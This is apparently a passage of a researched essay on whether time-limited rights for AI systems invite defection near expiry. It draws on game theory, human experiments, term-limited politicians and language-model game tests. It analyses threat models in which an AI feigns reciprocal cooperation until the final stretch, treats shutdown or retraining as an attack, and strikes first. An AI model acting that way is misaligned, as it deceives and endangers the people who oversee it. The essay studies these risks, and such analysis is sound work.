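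The kind of doubt matters, though. Kreps and colleagues find that both sides cheat throughout if humans wonder whether the AI enjoys honest trade for its own sake but everybody knows that humans would rather cheat. If each side wonders whether the other enjoys honest trade, lasting cooperation becomes possible but not certain. This limits how much training an AI to value fair dealing could help if the AI remained sure that humans had no such values.

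A calculating AI behaves exactly like a reciprocating one until the final stretch of a trial period, so a legislature cannot learn which kind it is from the AI's honest record up to then.

### When the temptation is a decisive attack

The final stretch gets longer as the temptation to cheat grows relative to the gain from a round of honest trade. In the lower rows of this table, when only one party cheats, the victim loses as much as the cheat gains.

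| Lone cheat's payoff (*a*) | Victim's payoff (*b*) | Final stretch if *q* is 10% | Final stretch if *q* is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 62 rounds | 602 rounds |
| 10 | −10 | 602 rounds | 6,002 rounds |
| 100 | −100 | 6,002 rounds | 60,002 rounds |

Once the final stretch is longer than the game, the result guarantees nothing.

A further difficulty is that the victim of a decisive attack has no later round in which to retaliate. In step 3, by contrast, humans who trust the AI once too often lose *b* in a single round and then protect themselves by cheating too. For a decisive attack, the relevant uncertainty is therefore whether the other side would ever attack.

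Kreps and colleagues don't model such an attack, but one can apply their approach to the 10,000-trade game. Suppose one side thinks that the other will either attack in the current round or never attack. The first side can attack now, or trade until the last round and attack then. Waiting earns it an extra 3 for each trade before the last one if the other side never attacks, but loses it 1,000 if the other side attacks now, because it then gets nothing instead of its payoff from an open fight.

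| Trades left | Chance of a peaceful partner needed to make waiting worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.2% |
| 1,000 | 25% |
| 100 | 77% |
| 10 | 97% |

So two rational parties need not fight in round 1, even when a decisive attack is possible. At the start, a chance of about one in thirty that the other side is peaceful is enough to make holding back worthwhile, but towards the end that chance is far too small.

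Attacks would probably begin long before the last few trades, because each calculating side also wants to strike first. A side that delays its attack by one round gains 3. It loses 1,000 if the other side attacks in the current round, and 4,000 if the other side attacks in the next one, because the result is then a mutual attack instead of a successful surprise. The expected losses equal the gain when the chance of an attack is about 0.06 per cent in each round. In equilibrium, calculating sides start to attack at random at roughly that rate. If one side's rate were higher, the other would attack sooner, and if it were lower, the other would wait.

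This dangerous period lasts for about the final 3,800 trades if each side initially gives the other a 10 per cent chance of being peaceful, and about the final 1,150 if each gives the other a 50 per cent chance. As in the original model, a longer term doesn't lengthen it. But at 10 per cent it is about sixty times as long as the final stretch for ordinary cheating, and at one trade a day it would fill a ten-year grant.

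An AI might struggle to believe there is even a 10 per cent chance that humans won't attack, because shutting it down or retraining it counts as an attack, and a legislature that sets an expiry date usually wants to keep both options.

### Settling for nearly the best, or losing count

Rational players may also settle for slightly less than the highest possible payoff. In 1980 the economist Roy Radner studied *epsilon-equilibria*, in which no player could gain more than some small amount, epsilon, by changing strategy. Suppose two traders with no courts to enforce their deals trade honestly for 10,000 rounds, each ready to cheat in every later round if the other cheats once. Each earns 30,000. The most either could earn by deviating is 30,002, from cheating only in the last round. A trader content to come within a hundredth of a per cent of the maximum wouldn't bother, and the proportional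 gain shrinks as the game gets longer.

If the attack is decisive, a party gets 31,000 by trading honestly to the end and 34,997 by attacking in the last round. Few parties would overlook a gain of 13 per cent. The gain would fall below 1 per cent only if the term lasted about 133,000 trades, or some 364 years at one a day. Even then, a party would overlook it only if it kept judging the gain against the total for the whole term. If it reconsidered in the last round, it would be comparing 5,000 for attacking with 1,003 for trading honestly.

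Abraham Neyman suggested a different limitation in 1985. He had each player choose a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them depending on what the other player does. Tit-for-tat needs only two states. In a game of 100 rounds, a machine with 50 states that faces a partner who always cooperates gets the same input every time, so it starts repeating itself after at most 50 rounds. If it cheats in round 100, it must also have cheated in some earlier round, when its partner could still punish it. If neither player's machine has enough states to count to the last round, both can cooperate throughout.

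Limited memory seems unlikely to protect anyone from a capable AI. Counting to 10,000 takes only 14 bits of memory, and the expiry date would be in the statute, so both the AI and the government would know it. Radner's assumption that players tolerate small losses is more plausible, since human institutions often leave small gains unclaimed. But more capable AI systems would presumably leave fewer of them unclaimed, and near-rationality is no reason to expect an AI to ignore a large gain.

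### Programs that read each other

The premise that neither side can bind itself might fail for AI systems in a way that it doesn't for people. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before making its move. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes the simplest solution, in which each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and a player who submits anything else meets defection. The pair of programs is called a *program equilibrium*. It works in a game played only once, so a last round poses no special problem.

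A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is very fragile, because one changed line of code would end cooperation. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) use a result from mathematical logic to let programs with different code cooperate if each can prove that the other will. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a simpler program that cooperates outright 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulations happens to cooperate outright. Each simulation above it then copies that move, so both programs cooperate.

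That 1 per cent is harmless in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but it would be too much in the last round before expiry. A side that attacked such a program could expect 5,000 one time in a hundred and 1,000 otherwise, or 1,040 on average, compared with 1,003 for peace. For peace to remain the better choice, the program could cooperate outright no more than about once in 1,300 times.

Both sides would also need to be able to read each other's code, with a guarantee that it was the code that would actually run. An AI can at least hand over its code. But much of a modern AI is a vast array of numbers, and nobody can reliably work out from them what it would do in a situation it has never faced. The AI might also have another copy running elsewhere.

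Humans can offer even less, because a government has no source code and the closest substitute, a statute, doesn't determine what later officials will do. People could let a program make some decisions, such as whether to supply power to a data centre, but if officials could override it, the AI would have to predict what the officials would do.

Conitzer and Oesterheld describe another route, which they call disarmament. The players take turns permanently giving up some of their options, and each checks that the other has done so before giving up more. The AI would need to be able to check humans' actions, but not their reasoning. However, the options that would most worry an AI are shutting it down, retraining it and taking its property, and a legislature that permanently gave those up would have no reason to set an expiry date on the AI's rights.

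### Deciding alike

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who writes on decision theory, makes a more radical challenge in *The Truly Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008). He imagines humanity playing exactly 100 rounds against the Paperclipper, an AI that values only paperclips. Humanity plays for human lives and the Paperclipper plays for paperclips. If both cooperate throughout, about 100 million more people live than if both defect throughout. Yudkowsky thinks it isn't rational for both to defect in all 100 rounds.

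In the discussion below the post, Yudkowsky says he would cooperate if he thought the Paperclipper would "one-box on Newcomb's Problem" with him as the predictor. In that problem, a very accurate predictor offers two boxes. One holds a small prize, and the other holds a large prize only if the predictor foresaw that the player would take that box alone. One-boxers leave the small prize behind, reasoning that people who do so end up richer. A Paperclipper that reasoned this way about Yudkowsky would cooperate if it expected him to foresee its choice and respond in kind. This argument doesn't depend on reputation or on the Paperclipper being secretly kind, and Yudkowsky says it applies equally in every round, including the last. If the Paperclipper didn't behave as he expected, he might fall back on tit-for-tat.

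Decision theorists disagree about this reasoning. Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about what will happen. This favours cooperating with someone who thinks exactly as the agent does, since the other will then almost certainly cooperate too. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent considers only what its act causes, and one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite research in which one common kind of learning algorithm behaved more like a causal decision theorist, so a capable AI wouldn't necessarily reason in Yudkowsky's way.

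Even for agents that accept the evidential view, restraint is the better choice only if the two sides' decisions are fairly strongly linked. In the war game that follows expiry, each side gets 3,000 if both show restraint and 1,000 if both attack, while a lone attacker gets 5,000. If a side thinks the other will make the same choice as itself with probability *r*, restraint is worth 3,000*r* and attacking 5,000 − 4,000*r*. Restraint is better only if *r* is above five-sevenths, or about 71 per cent.

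Several commenters on the post doubted that humans and a Paperclipper could be linked like this. One pointed out that nobody can assume the Paperclipper decides as people do without knowing that both grew out of the same program. Another replied that two minds might reason the same way but want different things. That seems possible for an AI that learned much of its reasoning from human writing. But the other party here would be a legislature, whose decision depends on elections, lobbying and party discipline as well as reasoning.

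The link also has to run in both directions. An AI might become good at predicting a legislature, which does much of its arguing in public. Legislators would then have a reason to be peaceful, because the AI could foresee their choice and respond to it. But if they couldn't predict the AI, their choice wouldn't depend on the AI's, and it could attack without expecting them to have foreseen it.

Copies of a single AI would find it much easier to make the same choice. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that software is routinely copied, so an AI may well deal with a copy or near-copy of itself. If thousands of copies held rights that expired on the same day, they could all reach the same decision about whether to attack without communicating.

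## What do people do when they know which round is the last?

In experiments, people who know which round is the last usually cooperate at first and stop shortly before the end. If they play the whole game many times with new partners, most of them learn to stop a little earlier each time. It is less clear how far back this process would eventually go. If it reached the first round, an expiring grant of rights would lead to conflict from the start. If it stopped before then, the danger would come only near the end of the term.

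### How the late collapse develops

In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (1986), Selten and Stoecker had 35 first-year students in Bielefeld play 25 games of ten rounds each. In every round, two players each chose a high or low price. If both chose high, each earned 60 pfennigs, and if both chose low, each earned 10. If only one chose low, that player earned 145 and the other lost 50. The students sat in separate rooms, gave their decisions over an intercom and changed opponents after each game.

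Players had to learn to cooperate before they learned to stop cooperating. Selten and Stoecker looked for games in which both players cooperated for at least the first four rounds and, after the first defection, both defected in every remaining round. The share of games that followed this pattern rose from 18 per cent in the first five to 96 per cent in the last five.

After that, the students planned to defect earlier and earlier. The average planned round fell from 9.2 in the 13th game to 7.4 in the 25th, counting round 11 for any player who never meant to defect. The students played in six separate groups, and by the last game the average was 5.5 in one group and 9.0 in another. Selten and Stoecker could not tell whether cooperation would eventually disappear or settle at some lower level.

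One explanation for the shift is a simple learning rule. A player whose opponent defects first may plan to defect one round earlier in the next game. If both defect in the same round, each may also move one round earlier, but is less likely to. A player who defects first may move one round later, because the opponent might have kept cooperating for longer. Only 21 of 585 observed responses went in a direction that this rule excludes. So cooperation can unravel even if nobody works backwards from the last round, because players only need to notice that someone else defected before they did.

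The averages are partly estimates, because a player whose opponent defects first never reveals when they would have defected. This happened in 198 of 621 cases. Selten and Stoecker settled 84 of them from the students' written reasons and estimated the rest.

Andreoni and Miller (1993) seemed to find the opposite. Fourteen people played 20 ten-round games, and their average first defection moved from round 1.5 in the first game to round 5.5 in the last.

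In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) offer a convincing explanation of the conflict. They reanalysed the raw data from five earlier experiments with 340 participants, including Andreoni and Miller's, and ran a new experiment with 212 people at New York University. Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, most adopt a *threshold strategy*: they cooperate until a chosen round or until their partner defects, whichever comes first, and then defect for good. In the older experiments, the share of play that fitted such a strategy rose from 52 per cent in the first game to 79 per cent in the last. In the new one, it rose from 60 to 85 per cent.

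The first defection therefore comes later on average as players learn to avoid erratic early defections, even though those with a settled plan learn to move their thresholds earlier. In the most cooperative version of the new experiment, the round in which established cooperation most often broke down moved about one round earlier every ten games.

### Why some games unravel faster than others

People cooperate more in longer games. A common explanation is that reasoning back from a distant last round is difficult, but a longer game also makes cooperation more valuable. Embrey and colleagues designed their experiment to separate these two explanations. If the difficulty of reasoning back were the main reason, a distant expiry date would do little to restrain a capable AI.

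On the scale that Kreps and colleagues used (1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection), a lone defector gets 1 + *g* and the victim gets −*ℓ*. Suppose a player is choosing between defecting from the start and cooperating until the partner defects, and thinks the partner is doing one or the other. In a game of *H* rounds, cooperating earns *H* against a cooperator and −*ℓ* against a defector. Defecting earns 1 + *g* against a cooperator and 0 against a defector. The two choices are equally good when the chance *p* that the partner is a cooperator satisfies

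*pH* − (1 − *p*)*ℓ* = *p*(1 + *g*), which gives *p* = *ℓ* / (*H* − 1 + *ℓ* − *g*).

A player needs less trust to start cooperating when *p* is lower. The formula omits the option of cooperating for a while and then defecting, so it roughly indicates how people begin but doesn't fully describe the best strategy.

In the experiment, mutual cooperation earned each player 51 points and mutual defection 39. A lone defector got 87 points and the victim 5 in the high-temptation version, compared with 63 and 22 in the low-temptation version. Each participant played only one version, with either four or eight rounds to a game.

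| Version | Trust needed (*p*) | Cooperation in round 1, first game | Cooperation in round 1, 30th game | Cooperation in last round, first game | Cooperation in last round, 30th game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High temptation, 4 rounds | 100% | 48% | 15% | 14% | 0% |
| High temptation, 8 rounds | 41% | 44% | 58% | 22% | 3% |
| Low temptation, 4 rounds | 41% | 45% | 45% | 18% | 0% |
| Low temptation, 8 rounds | 19% | 57% | 88% | 26% | 9% |

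The games in the two middle rows require the same amount of trust, although one is twice as long as the other. Over the whole experiment, Embrey and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in first-round cooperation between them. This suggests that a longer game encourages cooperation mainly by making cooperation worth more, which would matter to an AI as much as to a student.

For the sale without contract law, a term of 10,000 trades lowers the trust needed to about one chance in 20,000. For a decisive attack, the same formula gives 3.7 per cent at the start, rising to 100 per cent when about 1,333 trades remain. The 3.2 per cent calculated earlier is slightly lower than the starting figure because that calculation allowed a side to wait and attack in the last round.

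In the high-temptation, four-round game, even with a partner certain to reciprocate, cooperating throughout earned no more than defecting from the first round (204 points either way). Nearly half of players still cooperated in the first round of their first game, but by the 30th game only 15 per cent did.

Because thirty games are too few to show where the process ends, Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each participant's choices and simulated 1,000 games. In the low-temptation, eight-round version, more than 80 per cent of simulated players still cooperated in the first round, but only 20 per cent did in the fourth and 9 per cent in the fifth. In the other three versions, cooperation soon fell below 10 per cent. When they simulated the players from the most cooperative version with the high-temptation payoffs, cooperation fell below 10 per cent within 50 games. How fast cooperation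 unravels seems to depend more on the payoffs than on who is playing.

### Do people see the end coming?

People do seem to anticipate the collapse of cooperation in finite games. In Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel's *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, players of these games stated what they expected their partners to do, and their expectations were generally accurate. This matters because a capable AI would notice the last-round problem. Human cooperation would therefore be less reassuring if people hadn't noticed the problem than if they had thought carefully about the last round and decided not to exploit it.

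McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) ran a version of the centipede game in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*. Players alternate, and on each turn a player either takes the larger share of a growing pile of money, which ends the game, or passes. By backward induction, the first player should take the larger share at once, but according to EconPort, this happened in only 7 per cent of four-move games and 1 per cent of six-move games. When the payoffs were higher, it happened in 15 per cent of games.

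Caltech's magazine reported that only one of the 138 participants took the money at every opportunity. Participants became more likely to take it with every move, but nine people passed even on the fourth and last move, when passing could only reduce their own payoff. McKelvey and Palfrey show that a small proportion of altruists could account for much of this behaviour, because selfish players who might be facing an altruist also have a reason to pass. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) repeated the experiment and found that play unravelled somewhat faster.

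Experiments with skilled players have had mixed results. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) found that expert chess players were more likely to follow backward induction against other experts than against students. Levitt, List and Sadoff (2011) found no such systematic difference. But the chess players in the second experiment often followed backward induction in another game, where one player's gain was the other's loss. This suggests that they could reason backwards but chose not to act on it when both sides could gain by continuing.

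Players' beliefs about their partner affect how much they cooperate. Andreoni and Miller told some players that they had a 50 per cent chance of facing a computer that played tit-for-tat, and these players cooperated the most. This fits the 1982 model of Kreps and colleagues, in which a selfish player cooperates because the partner might be a reciprocator. But the fit is incomplete because, as Selten and Stoecker point out, the model predicts experienced players' behaviour from the first game, whereas real players have to learn it.

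Groups may cooperate less than individuals, which is worrying because legislatures and companies are groups. Embrey and colleagues describe an experiment by Kagel and McGee (2016) in which pairs of people discussed each move and acted as a single player. These teams defected earlier than individuals, and their cooperation unravelled faster. They tried to defect one round before their opponents, without considering that the opponents might be planning the same thing.

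### The same players for a month

A laboratory session lasts a few hours, so most experiments stop while behaviour is still changing. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Mao, Dworkin and colleagues had the same people play online for 20 consecutive weekdays. Of the 113 who started, 94 finished. Each day they played 20 games of ten rounds, with a new random partner for every game. Each player earned 5 points if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 7 and the other got 1.

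During the first week, cooperation unravelled in the usual way, with the first defection coming earlier from day to day. After about the seventh day, the daily changes were no longer statistically significant. Players still defected near the end of most games, but they cooperated again at the start of the next one. Over the whole month, the overall cooperation rate stayed above 84 per cent.

Mao and colleagues attribute this stability to 36 players, almost 40 per cent of the total, whom they call *resilient cooperators*. In at least 80 per cent of their games after the first week, these players cooperated until their partner defected. They did so even though they earned less than the others on every day after the first. The other players gradually learned how common such partners were and settled on defecting only in the last few rounds, because defecting earlier would have meant giving up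 too much profitable cooperation.

Some players who began by cooperating later gave up. One explained that "it became evident that I was only being cheated over and over again". In a single session, this player would have looked like a cooperator, so short experiments probably overstate how many people would keep cooperating.

To see whether stable cooperation would last, Mao and colleagues simulated players who adjust to what they have seen. With no resilient cooperators, defection spread back to the first round over 400 games. When 40 per cent of the players were resilient, cooperation stayed stable for at least 4,000 games. Cooperation eventually disappeared when fewer than about 10 per cent were resilient.

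This differs from the slow decline that Embrey and colleagues expect. Their simulations suggest that cooperative types slow the unravelling only a little, although they do not rule out that it eventually stops. Conditions in Mao and colleagues' experiment favoured cooperation. The temptation to defect was fairly low, and players could guess that they would meet the same anonymous partners again. The proportion of resilient cooperators would probably change with the payoffs. A month of real play is still better evidence than a simulation, but only for similar games.

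### Politicians who cannot stand again

Term limits provide evidence from outside the laboratory. A governor who can't run for re-election has less reason to please voters, much as a trader in the last round has less reason to please a partner.

Besley and Case (1995), in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, studied US governors from 1950 to 1986. According to the teaching slides *Lecture 12 Politicians II*, the study estimates the effect of term limits by comparing years when a state's governor could run again with years when the governor could not. States differ in many ways, so simply comparing those that have term limits with those that don't would be misleading. The study's regression also allows each state its own average level of taxes or spending and each year its own national average, and it controls for matters such as state income.

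Besley and Case found that taxes, spending and other policies changed when a term limit barred the governor from running again, but only if the governor was a Democrat. State income was lower in those years. An earlier version, *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices* (1993), also reports that the Democratic party did worse in elections after a Democratic governor's last permitted term. A party continues after its governors leave office, so it has a reason to restrain them, but evidently it did not restrain them enough to prevent these changes.

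In a state with a two-term limit, a governor who can't run again has already won re-election and has several years of experience. Those advantages, rather than the end date, might explain any difference in performance from governors who can run again.

*Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, 2011) separates the effect of a known end date from the effect of experience and selection. To measure the first, it compares first-term governors in states that allowed only one term with first-term governors who could run again. Both groups had won one election and had the same time in office. To measure the second, it compares governors in different terms who had the same eligibility to run again.

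Both effects matter and are about the same size. Economic growth was higher, and taxes, spending and borrowing costs were lower, when governors could run again. The same was true under re-elected governors compared with first-term ones. For a re-elected governor in a final term, the two effects work against each other and can cancel out. This helps explain why the higher taxes and spending under term-limited governors in the mid-twentieth century later seemed to disappear. It also means a holder that performs well in the last years of a grant might have performed even better without an end date.

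Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used government audits to study Brazilian mayors, who were limited to two consecutive terms. Second-term mayors were more corrupt than mayors who could run again. To check that this was not just because different kinds of people win re-election, they also compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who went on to win it. The effect of the last term was larger where courts were less likely to punish corruption, which fits the argument that an end date does most harm where nobody can enforce honest behaviour.

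Last-term conduct isn't always worse, because politicians freed from elections may do what they privately prefer. List and Sturm found that electoral incentives strongly affected governors' environmental policies between 1960 and 2000. Smart and Sturm argue in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability* that term limits can help voters. A term limit makes re-election less valuable, so a politician with unpopular aims has less reason to hide them in the first term, and voters can then vote that politician out.

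A legislature could try something similar by promising at most one renewal of an AI's rights. A badly motivated AI would then have less to gain from behaving well during the first term and might reveal itself sooner. But this helps only if it reveals itself through something like overcharging customers. After a decisive attack, humans could not replace it the way voters can replace a bad governor at the next election.

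### What carries over to AI systems

The evidence on governors and mayors is most relevant to ordinary trade between humans and AIs. Officials in their last term changed taxes and stole more money, but they went on governing, and courts could still punish some of their crimes. An AI in the last years of its rights might likewise do worse work where nobody could prove it, while still fulfilling most of its contracts.

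A decisive attack is different because one defection can end the relationship for good. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, players cooperated more than 84 per cent of the time, yet only 15 to 20 per cent of games passed without any defection. If 40 per cent of players refuse to defect first, both partners would refuse in 16 per cent of games, which roughly matches this result. The 84 per cent is encouraging for traders who can recover from a bad last round, but the lower figure would matter more if the first defection were final. For a 90 per cent chance of peace, each side would need about a 95 per cent chance of never attacking first.

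Resilient cooperators also stabilised play because they survived exploitation. A player who lost 4 points in the last round found a new partner a few minutes later and cooperated again, whereas the victim of a decisive attack would not be there to do so.

Quick retaliation can't make up for this either. Embrey and colleagues report that cooperation rose dramatically when Friedman and Oprea (2012) let players change their moves at any moment instead of waiting for the next round. A player who defected early could gain only briefly before the other responded. Quick retaliation would help with a supplier that began to deliver late, but not with a decisive attack.

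The stakes in the laboratory were tiny. In the month-long experiment, cheating an honest partner in the last round earned an extra 2 points, worth about one US cent, and many people will give up a cent to feel they have behaved fairly. In the centipede game, higher payoffs made immediate taking more common, though still unusual. We can't infer much from either result about what people would do if they feared for their safety, or what an AI would do if it expected deletion.

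Laboratory players learn to defect earlier by playing a game to its end dozens of times, whereas a legislature would face the expiry of AI rights for the first time. The closest comparison for the legislature may be the last round of a player's first game, when 10 to 37 per cent of people cooperated in the experiments that Embrey and colleagues analysed. Beginners are more trusting than experienced players, but most still defect.

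An AI might already be as skilled as an experienced player at choosing when to defect. It could read the experimental literature and simulate the last years of a grant thousands of times before they arrived. If its copies shared what they learned, a single expiry in one country could teach all of them how people behave near the end. Its human partners might still behave like beginners, who defect less predictably and sometimes not at all.

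Many human players also seem to care about more than their own earnings. When Mao and colleagues asked the resilient cooperators why they kept cooperating, some mentioned the other player's welfare and others fairness or guilt. Some thought cooperation was better for them in the long run, and a few gave no reason. An AI need not share these motives, although it might acquire something like them from human writing or from training. Tests on current language models can show whether they behave as if they had these motives, at least when little is at stake.

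Even if an AI did have such motives, its copies might not vary in them as people do. Some people still cooperate in the last round, and a trader can estimate what proportion do by dealing with many partners. If copies of one AI all decide alike, honest dealings with hundreds of them would provide little more evidence of how they would act in the last round than honest dealings with one.

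## What do AI models do when the last round is announced?

Language models react to an announced last round in very different ways. Some cooperate until then and always defect in the last round, some play it much like the round before, and a few hardly cooperate at all. No model holds economic rights, so this evidence comes from short games that researchers describe to the models in writing and score with points.

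In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had three OpenAI models play ten-round games. Before each move, the model received the rules, the results so far and a choice between two options neutrally labelled "F" and "J". In the prisoner's dilemma, if GPT-4's partner defected once and then cooperated in every later round, GPT-4 never cooperated again. When the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it went back to cooperating in the third round.

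### The tenth round of ten

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, using the same kind of prompt. The evidence on last rounds comes from 7,668 ten-round plays of cooperation games, such as versions of the prisoner's dilemma and games in which players pay into a shared pot. Affonso told the models that there would be ten rounds and which round they had reached. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated.

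| Model | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 79% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 75% | 65% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 76% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 74% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 66% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 41% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 57% | 47% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

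Affonso describes three types of model. *Terminal cooperators*, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, cooperate in more than half of last rounds. *Strategic exploiters*, such as Gemini 3 Pro, cooperate in more than half of ninth rounds but in fewer than a tenth of last rounds. *Unconditional defectors*, such as GPT-5 Nano, cooperate less than 20 per cent of the time throughout. Affonso puts human cooperation in the last round at 10 to 20 per cent.

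Several models don't fit any of these types. Claude Sonnet 4.5 roughly halved its cooperation in the last round. Cooperation by Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 collapsed just as Gemini 3 Pro's did, but they had cooperated too rarely in round 9 to count as strategic exploiters.

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost equally often in round 9, but Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in round 10. A legislature would therefore learn little about round 10 from the record up to round 9, as would also be true with a calculating AI that imitates tit-for-tat.

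Affonso compares Gemini 3 Pro's play with the reputation-building that Kreps and colleagues described in 1982. The written reasoning of the Gemini 3 models often mentioned trust and reputation up to round 9, then switched to words such as "defect". But a model could play this way without intending to deceive anyone. Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the sale without contract law (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects). Against a partner playing tit-for-tat, cooperating in all 10 rounds earns 30 points, defecting only in the last round earns 32, and defecting in the last two earns 30. A model that just maximized its total against such a partner would therefore cooperate until the last round and then defect, as Gemini 3 Pro did.

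We can't tell from these games whether Gemini 3 Pro would defect earlier against a partner that planned to do the same. Affonso tested the nine most advanced models, including the Opus models and Gemini 3 Pro, only against simple programs with fixed strategies, once per program in each game. But in the human experiments, cooperation unravelled because players learned that others had defected before them. The samples are also small, with 61 plays for Gemini 3 Pro and 72 for Claude Opus 4.6. Even zero out of 61 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 per cent.

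### Values, or a missed calculation?

Affonso suggests that Claude models may cooperate in the last round because training has made cooperation a goal in itself for them. Even in that round, the models cited fairness and mutual benefit in their written reasoning. But Affonso acknowledges that the experiment can't rule out that they are simply not inclined to apply backward induction.

The difference matters because an AI that had merely missed the calculation could change its behaviour as soon as someone pointed it out, and with large sums at stake, someone probably would.

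Affonso's other results suggest that the 57 per cent depends on what Claude Opus 4.6's partners had just done. Over the whole game, it cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated, but only 4.5 per cent of the time after its partner had defected. If it responded the same way in the last round, it would reach 57 per cent when about three-fifths of its partners had just cooperated. That is plausible, since some of the programs always defected or chose at random. A partner that had just cooperated might then have received cooperation in more than nine last rounds out of ten.

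On this reading, Claude Opus 4.6 mostly copied its partner's previous move and didn't adjust for the fact that nobody could retaliate. That habit could still come from its values or from a failure to work this out. In one of the games, players harvest a shared resource that collapses if they take too much, so holding back can be the selfish choice even in the last round.

Researchers could test the two explanations by asking the same model which last move would earn a purely selfish player the most. If it answered correctly but still cooperated when it played, a miscalculation would be unlikely to explain its cooperation.

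### How quickly new versions differ

Cooperation varies sharply between successive versions of the same product. Over all rounds, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5 per cent and GPT-5 Mini 6.3 per cent. Cooperation rose across Google's models, from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

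Affonso describes the OpenAI change as a 33-fold fall, but that figure compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model than GPT-5 Mini. The fall between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini is eightfold, which is still very large for models released little more than a year apart. The trends aren't steady either. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro (35.7 per cent against 56.2), while GPT-5.4 cooperated more than GPT-5.3 (48.4 per cent against 23.0).

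Last-round behaviour can change from one model to its successor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 32 per cent of last rounds and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 59 per cent. The exact size of this change is uncertain because each model played fewer than a hundred times.

A ten-year grant would outlast many such versions, so a test before the grant would reveal very little about how the holder would behave in the tenth year. Affonso's own results may not apply to the newer models released since April 2026, which could defect more or less often in the last round than their predecessors.

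### When chance decides the ending

Researchers have also told models the chance that a game will end after each round, instead of a fixed number of rounds. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which models played each other and ten classic strategies. Each tournament had 24 places, and after each of its five phases the more successful players took places from the less successful ones. The table shows how often two of the models cooperated.

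| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o Mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

With these payoffs, cooperation can be worthwhile only if the chance of another round is at least a half, even with a partner who punishes defection for ever. Gemini 2.5 Flash therefore adapted well, cooperating only when another round was likely enough to make it worthwhile. GPT-4o Mini cooperated most when it had the least reason to, and disappeared from the 75 per cent tournament after two phases. By the end, Gemini 2.5 Flash held 16 of the 24 places.

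The 75 per cent figures are weaker evidence than they look. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. GPT-4o Mini's 96 per cent comes from only about 120 decisions, because the games were short and it disappeared early. In the later phases, Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly met copies of itself and a strategy that always opens with defection, which would have pushed its cooperation rate down further.

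Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, compared fixed and random endings using six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In the "Finite" sessions, they told the models that a game would last one, two or four rounds. In the "Dice" sessions, the game had a 0, 50 or 75 per cent chance of continuing after each round, which gives the same average lengths.

| Average number of rounds | Cooperation with a fixed ending | Cooperation with a random ending |
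|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 33% |
| 2 | 21% | 38% |
| 4 | 24% | 38% |

Both descriptions in the first row refer to the same game, because a game with no chance of continuing lasts one round. Yet the models cooperated twice as often when the description was worded as a chance of continuing. Zheng and colleagues think that wording about the future may encourage cooperation even when there are no more rounds to come.

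Almost all of that gap comes from two Anthropic models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in every game that had a zero chance of continuing, but in only 37.5 per cent of games described as lasting one round. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 62.5 and 25 per cent. If later models still react like this, the wording of an expiry clause could matter as well as its legal effect.

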